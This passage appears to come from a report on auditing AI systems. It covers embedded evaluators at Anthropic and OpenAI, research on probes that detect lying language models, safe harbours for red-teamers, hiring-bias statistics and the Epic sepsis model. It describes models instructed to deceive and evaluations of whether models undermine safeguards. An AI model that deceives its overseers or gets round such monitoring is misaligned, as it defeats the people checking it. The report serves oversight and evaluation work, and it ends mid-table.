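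### Why outputs may not be enough, and why developers hold back

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, so a tester who tries a few thousand learns little about the rest. A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a product separately. SecureBio could find the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only because OpenAI had switched off the filter.

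White-box testers can also search for failures more efficiently, because they can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, whereas black-box testers have to guess and try again. They may find out why a failure happens, which helps the developer fix more than the single example. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have training data, documentation and the results of internal tests as well.

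The argument for letting testers see more than a system's outputs is strongest for claims that the system never fails in some way, because one hidden failure would disprove them. It is weaker for claims about how often the system fails, because the outputs are what users experience.

Developers usually give three reasons for limiting access: trade secrets, privacy and security. All three have some basis. With only ordinary paid access, researchers have inferred technical characteristics of a commercial model, extracted text from its training data and trained imitations on its answers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Logs contain customers' conversations, some of them about health or money. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says some safety information would help malicious users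 and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

Casper and colleagues answer that technical, physical and legal safeguards can make deep access much safer. A tester can work on the developer's premises, on its machines and under a confidentiality agreement, without holding a copy of the weights. This protects better against theft than against an assessor who later joins a competitor and still knows what they saw. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which probably help with the second risk.

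Testers also keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model on them. In a pilot covered by MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Google DeepMind staff expect that guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

### How much access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of model access with the value of two other things an auditor might ask for, more queries and more computing power. They simulated three audits in which a small neural network, called a probe, acted as the auditor. They trained the probe on examples with known answers, then scored it on new examples. They did this 64 times for each combination of access, number of queries and probe size.

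The fairness audit measured the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) on artificial data, adjusting the training so that some had large gaps and others small ones. The probe estimated the gap from a model's responses to between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of a reasonable size, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate the two averages.

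In the manipulation audit's scenario, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different query, chosen to reverse the decision while looking about equally confident. A lender could hide a rejection this way. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 more classifiers and measured how well the probe separated honest from manipulated answers using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1.

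With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had and however large it was, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. Together, these gains brought the probe's score to about 0.69, averaged over all query budgets and probe sizes, including very small ones. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data made little difference.

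A real auditor can also avoid this problem by running a saved copy of the model, because the trick works only while the developer controls the auditor's access to the model.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four existing language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Each model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

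Access to the internal layer nearest the output made the biggest difference, adding 0.13 to AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. Results varied widely between models. From the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral. On the Mistral model, extra data could also make up for the missing layers.

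Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model under similar pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than guessing on two models. Training on more transcripts generally made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for some other reason. Poor performance on new kinds of lie matters because an auditor seldom knows in advance what kind to look for.

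The simulated fairness and manipulation audits used toy classifiers with five inputs each, so they are weak evidence of how a large commercial system would behave. The simulated lie-detection audit used models of realistic size, but only one task and benchmark data. Goyal and colleagues also needed many examples with known answers, which a real auditor may lack. They didn't vary access to weights, training data, documents or staff. Another method might do better with the same access, so their scores are a minimum for what an auditor could achieve.

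Even so, the reasoning about averages applies to models of any size. To check the hiring tool's impact ratio, an auditor should probably ask for more applicant records before asking for the weights. If the auditor suspects that the vendor is altering the answers, they should ask to run the software directly.

### Assessors who work inside the developer

An embedded assessor, a member of an outside organisation who works inside a developer, can in principle get every kind of access in the table above. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the main reason for wanting this access. It argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether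 its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

| | Scope | Duration | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No end date reported | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |
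| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | None reported | None reported | No separate terms reported |
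| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | None reported | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Goodfire will publish some findings |

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.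 This clearly improves on METR's Frontier Risk Report, from which some supporting details were removed without any note.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the lowest and needs approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic seems to have given up much of that control in METR's case, although it still chooses each evaluator's tier.

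Of the four agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November, the one with Apollo Research gives the most detail on staff contact. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine training, tests and internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will see relevant code, data and training results, including the models' written reasoning where available, and can query versions saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

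Apollo has a harder time publishing what employees tell it. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, if an engineer told an assessor that the company had skipped a safety check, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

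Transluce, a non-profit, describes the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Those staff can read the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one internal-only model, along with selected alignment tests and transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can request more material and will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings, including findings about internal models that are withheld from the public. The two organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

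Goodfire's role looks the least like an audit. The "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer.

### Is this employee-level access?

Altman promised employee-like access, but many safety researchers say OpenAI has not delivered it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees help assessors find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's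 assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. This would probably discourage anyone with something awkward to report.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

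OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

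The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access and has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. The pilots are probably still worthwhile because they let outsiders examine unreleased models and training records, which product testing can't do. But they fall well short of GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which in September recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a dispute. Apollo's four-month pilot and Transluce's six-week pilot are not continuous, although Transluce can escalate disputes as far as the board committee.

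The dispute also involves three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three were closely involved in the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer.

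These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have a genuine complaint about a leak and also be retreating from a promise. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom. The three researchers regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's commitment and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. thezvi adds that, justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors. That would make an assessor's right to interview staff less useful.

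### Testers without an invitation

Most outside testers have no agreement with the developer and use the public product. Its terms of service typically forbid bypassing the safeguards or collecting outputs in bulk, which a red-teamer or fairness auditor may need to do. These terms help protect against people who use the same methods to steal data or copy models. But a company can also enforce them against testers by closing their accounts or suing. Reid Southen, a film artist, lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it could produce near-copies of film frames.

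American researchers also worry about criminal law, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In 2020 a federal court considered whether academics could create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and concluded that breaking a site's terms alone would not violate the Act. That helps anyone who audits a hiring tool from outside, but a company can still sue for breach of contract. Defending against even a weak lawsuit is expensive, so a threatening letter may be enough to end a small project.

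Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, including Southen, proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers for two commitments:

- A legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows rules on disclosing faults responsibly.
- A technical safe harbour, in which the developer protects such researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting an independent body vet them or by offering a fair appeal.

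They considered companies' own researcher-access programmes an inadequate substitute, because the company chooses the participants and may favour friendly ones. Many software companies already make similar promises to security researchers.

Independent vetting can largely stop criminals from getting research accounts by posing as researchers, and a promise that covers only good-faith work wouldn't protect someone who used the results to do harm. Settling who decides what counts as good faith is harder, because a company that decides for itself can withdraw protection from the researcher whose findings embarrass it most. A developer's promise also can't bind prosecutors, or other companies whose systems or copyrights the testing affects.

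## How to audit a system for unequal treatment of groups

Checking a fairness claim mostly means counting past decisions. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing what to count and getting a complete list of decisions are much harder.

### The decision and the groups

Hiring involves many decisions, and the auditor has to choose one to examine. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes seven stages at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An employer sends in a vacancy, a member of staff turns it into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns profiles, and the same member of staff picks a shortlist by hand. A gap between men and women on the shortlist could arise at any stage. The agency kept no record of the candidates the platform left out, so the audit couldn't establish whether the search itself favoured anyone.

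A workable definition includes everyone who faced the decision as well as those who got through, for example "advanced to interview, out of everyone who applied". Counting only applicants whose CVs a recruiter opened would leave out anyone the tool ranked too low for the recruiter to reach.

Which groups to compare depends on the country and its law. New York City requires figures for sex and race. An Indian auditor would also want caste, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes the evidence on Indian hiring as thin and mixed. In Barcelona the starkest gap was in age. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in five years of records, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. A selection rate can't reveal this, because the group has no applicants. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. Such a complete absence might partly come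 from how the agency stored its records, so an auditor should ask about that before calling it exclusion.

### Records or invented cases

The best evidence is normally a complete record of real decisions, with each applicant's group, the score, the version of the tool, the decision and, if known, the outcome. If the tool is new or the vendor won't hand over records, the auditor can test the tool on invented applicants. This shows how the tool responds to a difference the auditor has chosen, but only real records show what happens to the people who actually apply, with all their differences in schooling, work history and address.

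### Which kind of equality

"Equal treatment" can mean at least three things:

- Equal selection rates: the tool advances the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the tool rejects the same share of suitable people in each group, and advances the same share of unsuitable people.
- Calibration: a score means the same thing for everyone, so that among people who score 7, the same share of each group turns out to be suitable.

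In 2016 these definitions came into public conflict over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants, with a medium or high score counted as a warning.

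| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Faced new charges within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Received a warning | 59% | 35% |
| Received a warning, among those with no new charges | 45% | 23% |
| Received no warning, among those with new charges | 28% | 48% |
| Faced new charges, among those with a warning | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's article *Machine Bias* focused on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a warning. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a warning was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. Both sides' calculations were correct. Equal reliability of this kind is related to calibration but is a coarser measure.

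The two demands conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another, and that in both groups the score flags 70% of the reoffenders and 70% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, of whom 350 reoffend. The other 150 are false alarms, which is 30% of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In the second group it flags 400 people, of whom 280 reoffend, and the 120 false alarms are 20% of the 600 people who do not.

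The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the group's base rate (the share who reoffend), *v* is the share of warnings that prove right, and *m* is the share of reoffenders the score misses. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, their false alarm rates must differ. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016. If a score is calibrated, its average among reoffenders and its average among non-reoffenders can't both be equal across groups unless the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

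The proofs do not show which demand to give up. A false warning can keep someone in jail, which is a good reason to care most about ProPublica's comparison. But a judge who reads a score needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant, which supports Northpointe. Both positions also rely on records of new charges rather than new crimes. If the police charge Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates and error rates are partly a product of policing.

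For hiring, auditors mostly use selection rates, at least partly because employers never learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so nobody can calculate how many good applicants the tool turned away. But selection rates ignore whether applicants are suited to the job. Raman and colleagues do not prescribe an outcome for general-purpose models, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because the right one depends on the use. An auditor of one tool with one use does have to choose, and should write the choice down before seeing the data. Otherwise it is easy to find some measure on which the tool looks fair.

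### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 300 in group B apply for a job, and the tool selects 200 from group A and 45 from group B. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and EU law has no equivalent threshold.

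The uncertainty comes from a standard formula, in which *a* and *b* are the numbers selected and *A* and *B* the numbers who applied:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/*b* − 1/*B* + 1/*a* − 1/*A*) = √(1/45 − 1/300 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.151

95% interval = 0.75 × e^(±1.96 × 0.151) ≈ 0.56 to 1.01

The formula uses logarithms because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, which makes its uncertainty lopsided.

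The auditor can report that the tool selected group B at three-quarters of group A's rate, that this is below the four-fifths threshold, and that the data are consistent with anything from a little over half of A's rate to parity. The auditor can't conclude that the tool discriminates, because a tool with no tendency to favour either group would produce a gap this large about one time in 20, and the ratio doesn't account for applicants' qualifications. The interval includes 1, but that doesn't show that the tool is fair, since most of the interval lies below 0.80. An accurate summary would be that the result is worrying but there were too few applicants to settle the question. The result also depends on very few people. If the tool had selected 48 applicants from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

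With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.61 to 0.93. That would rule out parity but still not show that the true ratio is below 0.80. Showing that would take about 21 times the original number of applicants (about 21,000 in group A and 6,300 in group B), which few employers have for a single job. Under the 1978 guidelines, a gap that meets the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A gap that breaks the rule may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

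### The calculation that New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely on an automated tool for hiring or promotion to obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor every year and publish a summary. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculations. If a tool advances people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio of each category. These calculations are done separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two, using the categories on a form that employers file with the federal government. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

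If a tool only gives people scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), of the audit firm Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences away from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. If the employer then interviews the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

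The rule sets no pass mark, so under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Many employers publish nothing, though some of those that don't publish may not be using a tool the law covers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports 18 posted audits among 391 employers.

### Combined groups

The city's rule includes a worked example in which the impact ratio is 0.979 for women and 0.84 for Black applicants. The table that combines sex and race compares every group with white men, and the ratio for Black men is 0.806. The lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, but it is based on 7 successes among 17 applicants. One more success would have raised it to 0.90.

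The example also contains an error. The combined groups add up to 172 successful Hispanic applicants out of 395, but the race table shows 204 out of 408. Applicants of unknown sex might explain the 13 extra applicants but not the 32 extra successes. With the lower figures, the Hispanic ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.97. Readers of such an audit should first check that its totals agree.

In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy and found no statistically detectable difference overall between men and women. Differences appeared when gender was combined with salary range or age. For jobs in the middle salary range, the agency shortlisted women at 0.786 times the rate of men, and the ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77. For non-binary candidates it was 0.295, from a sample of only 285.

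Every extra subdivision also adds another chance of a false alarm. The city's combined table compares 13 groups with a fourteenth. If those comparisons were independent, a faultless tool would have roughly an even chance of failing at least one of them at the 5% significance level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.4% for each of the 13. This makes real faults harder to find in small groups, so auditors should decide beforehand which combinations matter most.

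Local Law 144 also uses the group with the highest rate as the reference for all the others, and in a small sample that group is often ahead only by chance. In the city's example for scoring tools, the reference rate of 75% comes from 16 Hispanic men and 4 Pacific Islander men. Asian women get a ratio of 0.33 because 3 of 12 scored above the median, and the 95% interval for their comparison with the Hispanic men is about 0.12 to 0.92. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) objected that US practice has historically been to choose the protected group before looking at the data, and that choosing it afterwards undermines the statistics.

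### Looking for the cause

An auditor can use a low impact ratio to decide where to look next. For example, the 1,300 people behind the ratio of 0.75 might have applied for one of two jobs, with the tool advancing 25% of applicants for an office job and 12.5% for a warehouse job, regardless of group. If 600 of the 1,000 people in group A applied for the office job but only 60 of the 300 in group B did, the tool would advance 200 people from group A and 45 from group B. The ratio would be 1.00 within each job but 0.75 overall.

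If a gap between groups disappears when the auditor compares applicants for the same job, that would clear the tool but perhaps not the employer, who may have advertised an office job mainly where one group would see it. An auditor who adjusts for every difference between the groups can hide the unequal treatment the audit was meant to find. It is safer to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted figures and explain why they differ.

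A paired test checks whether a tool reacts to a marker of group, such as a name. Comparing similar cases doesn't establish this. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the marker, and counts how often the answers differ. Economists have long tested human employers this way. In one large American experiment, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies, distinctively Black names reduced the chance that an employer got in touch by 2.1 percentage points compared with distinctively white ones.

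Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applications for about 6,000 real US job postings, answering yes or no to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). None of the other 13 significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six showed no statistically significant gap after correction for 14 comparisons.

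The result of a paired test depends only on the pairs that received different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 1,396 pairs, favoring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. If the name made no difference, the split should have been about even. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even.

These effects are far too small to violate the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of applicants, so its gap of 2.12 points corresponds to an impact ratio of roughly 0.98. The largest gap, from a small Llama model, gives a ratio of about 0.93. Gaps of this size can still disadvantage thousands of people when a model screens a million.

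In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference between groups. The order of the list moved the results about as much as any name did. When a model ranked four candidates, the first one listed gained 0.11 of a place on average. An auditor who always put the white applicant first would therefore have mistaken an effect of position for racial bias.

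Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether their test could detect a gap by planting artificial ones of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but their estimate for a planted gap of 0.10 was indistinguishable from zero. Their result therefore rules out large differences much more firmly than small ones. In one side experiment, Black and white names were accidentally put on different applications, which created a false gap of 0.32 rating points. The gap shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications. The models nearly always recognised an undisguised paired test as a test of bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the rankings by mixing applications of different quality, only 2% of the models' own descriptions of the task mentioned bias, and the hiring rankings still showed no group difference.

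The results of paired tests depend heavily on the choice of marker. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, from lists that earlier researchers had checked against voter registration and mortgage records. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and a model may not associate it with the intended group. More importantly, a paired test holds everything else constant, so it can't detect whether a tool marks people down for career gaps or postcodes that are more common in one group. Outcome records can reveal that kind of disadvantage, which is the main reason to use them alongside paired tests.

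Both methods can miss some faults. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The study's data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Black patients were about 12% of this sample and 17.7% of those who scored high enough for automatic enrolment. By an impact ratio, the score would therefore have appeared to favour them. Changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score, because race was not an input.

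Yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with about 26% more chronic illnesses at the enrolment cut-off. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was, and did so about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost around $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

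Medical records that measured illness separately from cost made it possible to find the fault. An auditor should therefore ask what the decision is for and what the developer trained the system to predict, and look for independent data on how the two differ. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, may have trained it on managers' past ratings, although the employer cares about performance.

### Ways the data can mislead

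Pooling data from several employers can hide a difference in selection rates between groups or create one. Suppose one employer selects 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 15 of 100 from group B, and another selects 15 of 100 from A and 30 of 100 from B. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.50 at each employer but 1.00 in the pooled data. New York's rule lets an employer rely on an audit of data from many employers if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied 116 audits published under the law and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) adds that the law doesn't limit where or when the data were collected, and that some published audits seem to use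 data from outside New York. An auditor who pools data should at least publish the ratio for each employer.

The rule also permits invented test data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose applicant scores came from a random number generator. Such scores will normally look fair, but they provide no information about the tool.

Missing demographic data is the most common problem. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they covered. Gerchick and colleagues propose a check on how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown group, the auditor first supposes that they all belonged to group B and that the tool rejected every one, and then that it selected every one:

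*b*/(*B* + *x*) ≤ selection rate of group B ≤ (*b* + *x*)/(*B* + *x*)

With 100 unknown applicants in the worked example, group B's rate could be anywhere from 45/400 to 145/400, which puts the ratio between 0.56 and 1.81. When Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. The bounds rest on a deliberately extreme assumption. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.80, which is still enough reason to treat the published ratios with caution.

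Guessing missing demographic data is a poor solution. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that people in the industry still inferred race and sex from names, although the city's rules prohibit it. One client that had no gender records assumed an even split because the US population is about half male.

New York lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes the ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The auditor must still justify the omission and publish the group's numbers and selection rate. A ratio based on 17 people is nearly worthless, which is a reason to combine several years of records or run a paired test, where the auditor can create as many fictitious applicants from a small group as the test needs.

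The hardest fault to detect is a sample that the vendor has manipulated beforehand. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that they would never do so. The interviews describe vendors that resisted handing over data, and clients who gave full access only after the first results had shown a problem, though they don't document a case of a manipulated sample. A vendor can also falsify the model's answers, as in the simulations by Goyal and colleagues.

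Deletions that look like ordinary data cleaning can change the result of an audit. In the worked example, if the vendor deletes 30 rejected applicants from group B as "incomplete", the group's selection rate rises to 45 out of 270 and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The auditor should choose the date range in advance and extract the records directly from the employer's system. The number of rows should match a separate count, such as the confirmation emails the employer sent to applicants. Deleting duplicates and test accounts is legitimate, but the vendor should list every deleted row with a reason, and the auditor should calculate the ratio with and without the deleted rows.

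## How to stress-test performance when conditions change

The records behind a fairness audit cover one employer over one period. Anyone buying a system also needs to know how well it will work at another site or in a later year, which the developer's own test scores predict poorly.

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are records set aside before training. They tend to pick these at random from one collection, so the held-out patients come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training patients. A good score shows that the model hasn't merely memorised individual records, but not whether it has learned about the illness or about the hospital. Suppose a hospital photographs bedridden patients with a portable camera and everyone else with a fixed one. A model could score well by recognising the portable camera's grainier pictures, and the held-out pictures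 wouldn't expose this because they come from the same two cameras. The model would then fail at a clinic that uses the portable camera for everybody.

Testers look for such faults through external validation, which means testing the system on data from a place or period that the developer's data didn't cover.

### When fewer patients are ill

An alert can become much less useful at a new hospital even if it is as accurate as before for both ill patients and those who aren't ill. For example, an alert might fire for 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and stay silent for 90% of patients who aren't ill (its specificity). The table shows its results for 1,000 patients at a hospital where 10% are ill and 1,000 at one where 2% are.

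| Per 1,000 patients | 10% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, alarm | 80 | 16 |
| Ill, no alarm | 20 | 4 |
| Not ill, alarm | 90 | 98 |
| Not ill, no alarm | 810 | 882 |
| All alarms | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

Nurses in the first hospital answer about two alarms for each real case, and nurses in the second answer about seven. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who are ill (the base rate), *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity:

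share of alarms that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

To get back to 47% in the second hospital, the alert would have to fire for only about 1.8% of the patients who aren't ill, instead of 10%. An auditor can work this out without a new test if the hospital knows its base rate. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both hospitals, which is often too optimistic.

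### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals use Epic Systems' patient-record software, which includes a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

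In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They used the records of 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured an AUROC (the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above one without it) of 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

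The hospital's alert fired at a score of 6, which was within the range that Epic suggested. These are the results by hospital stay:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
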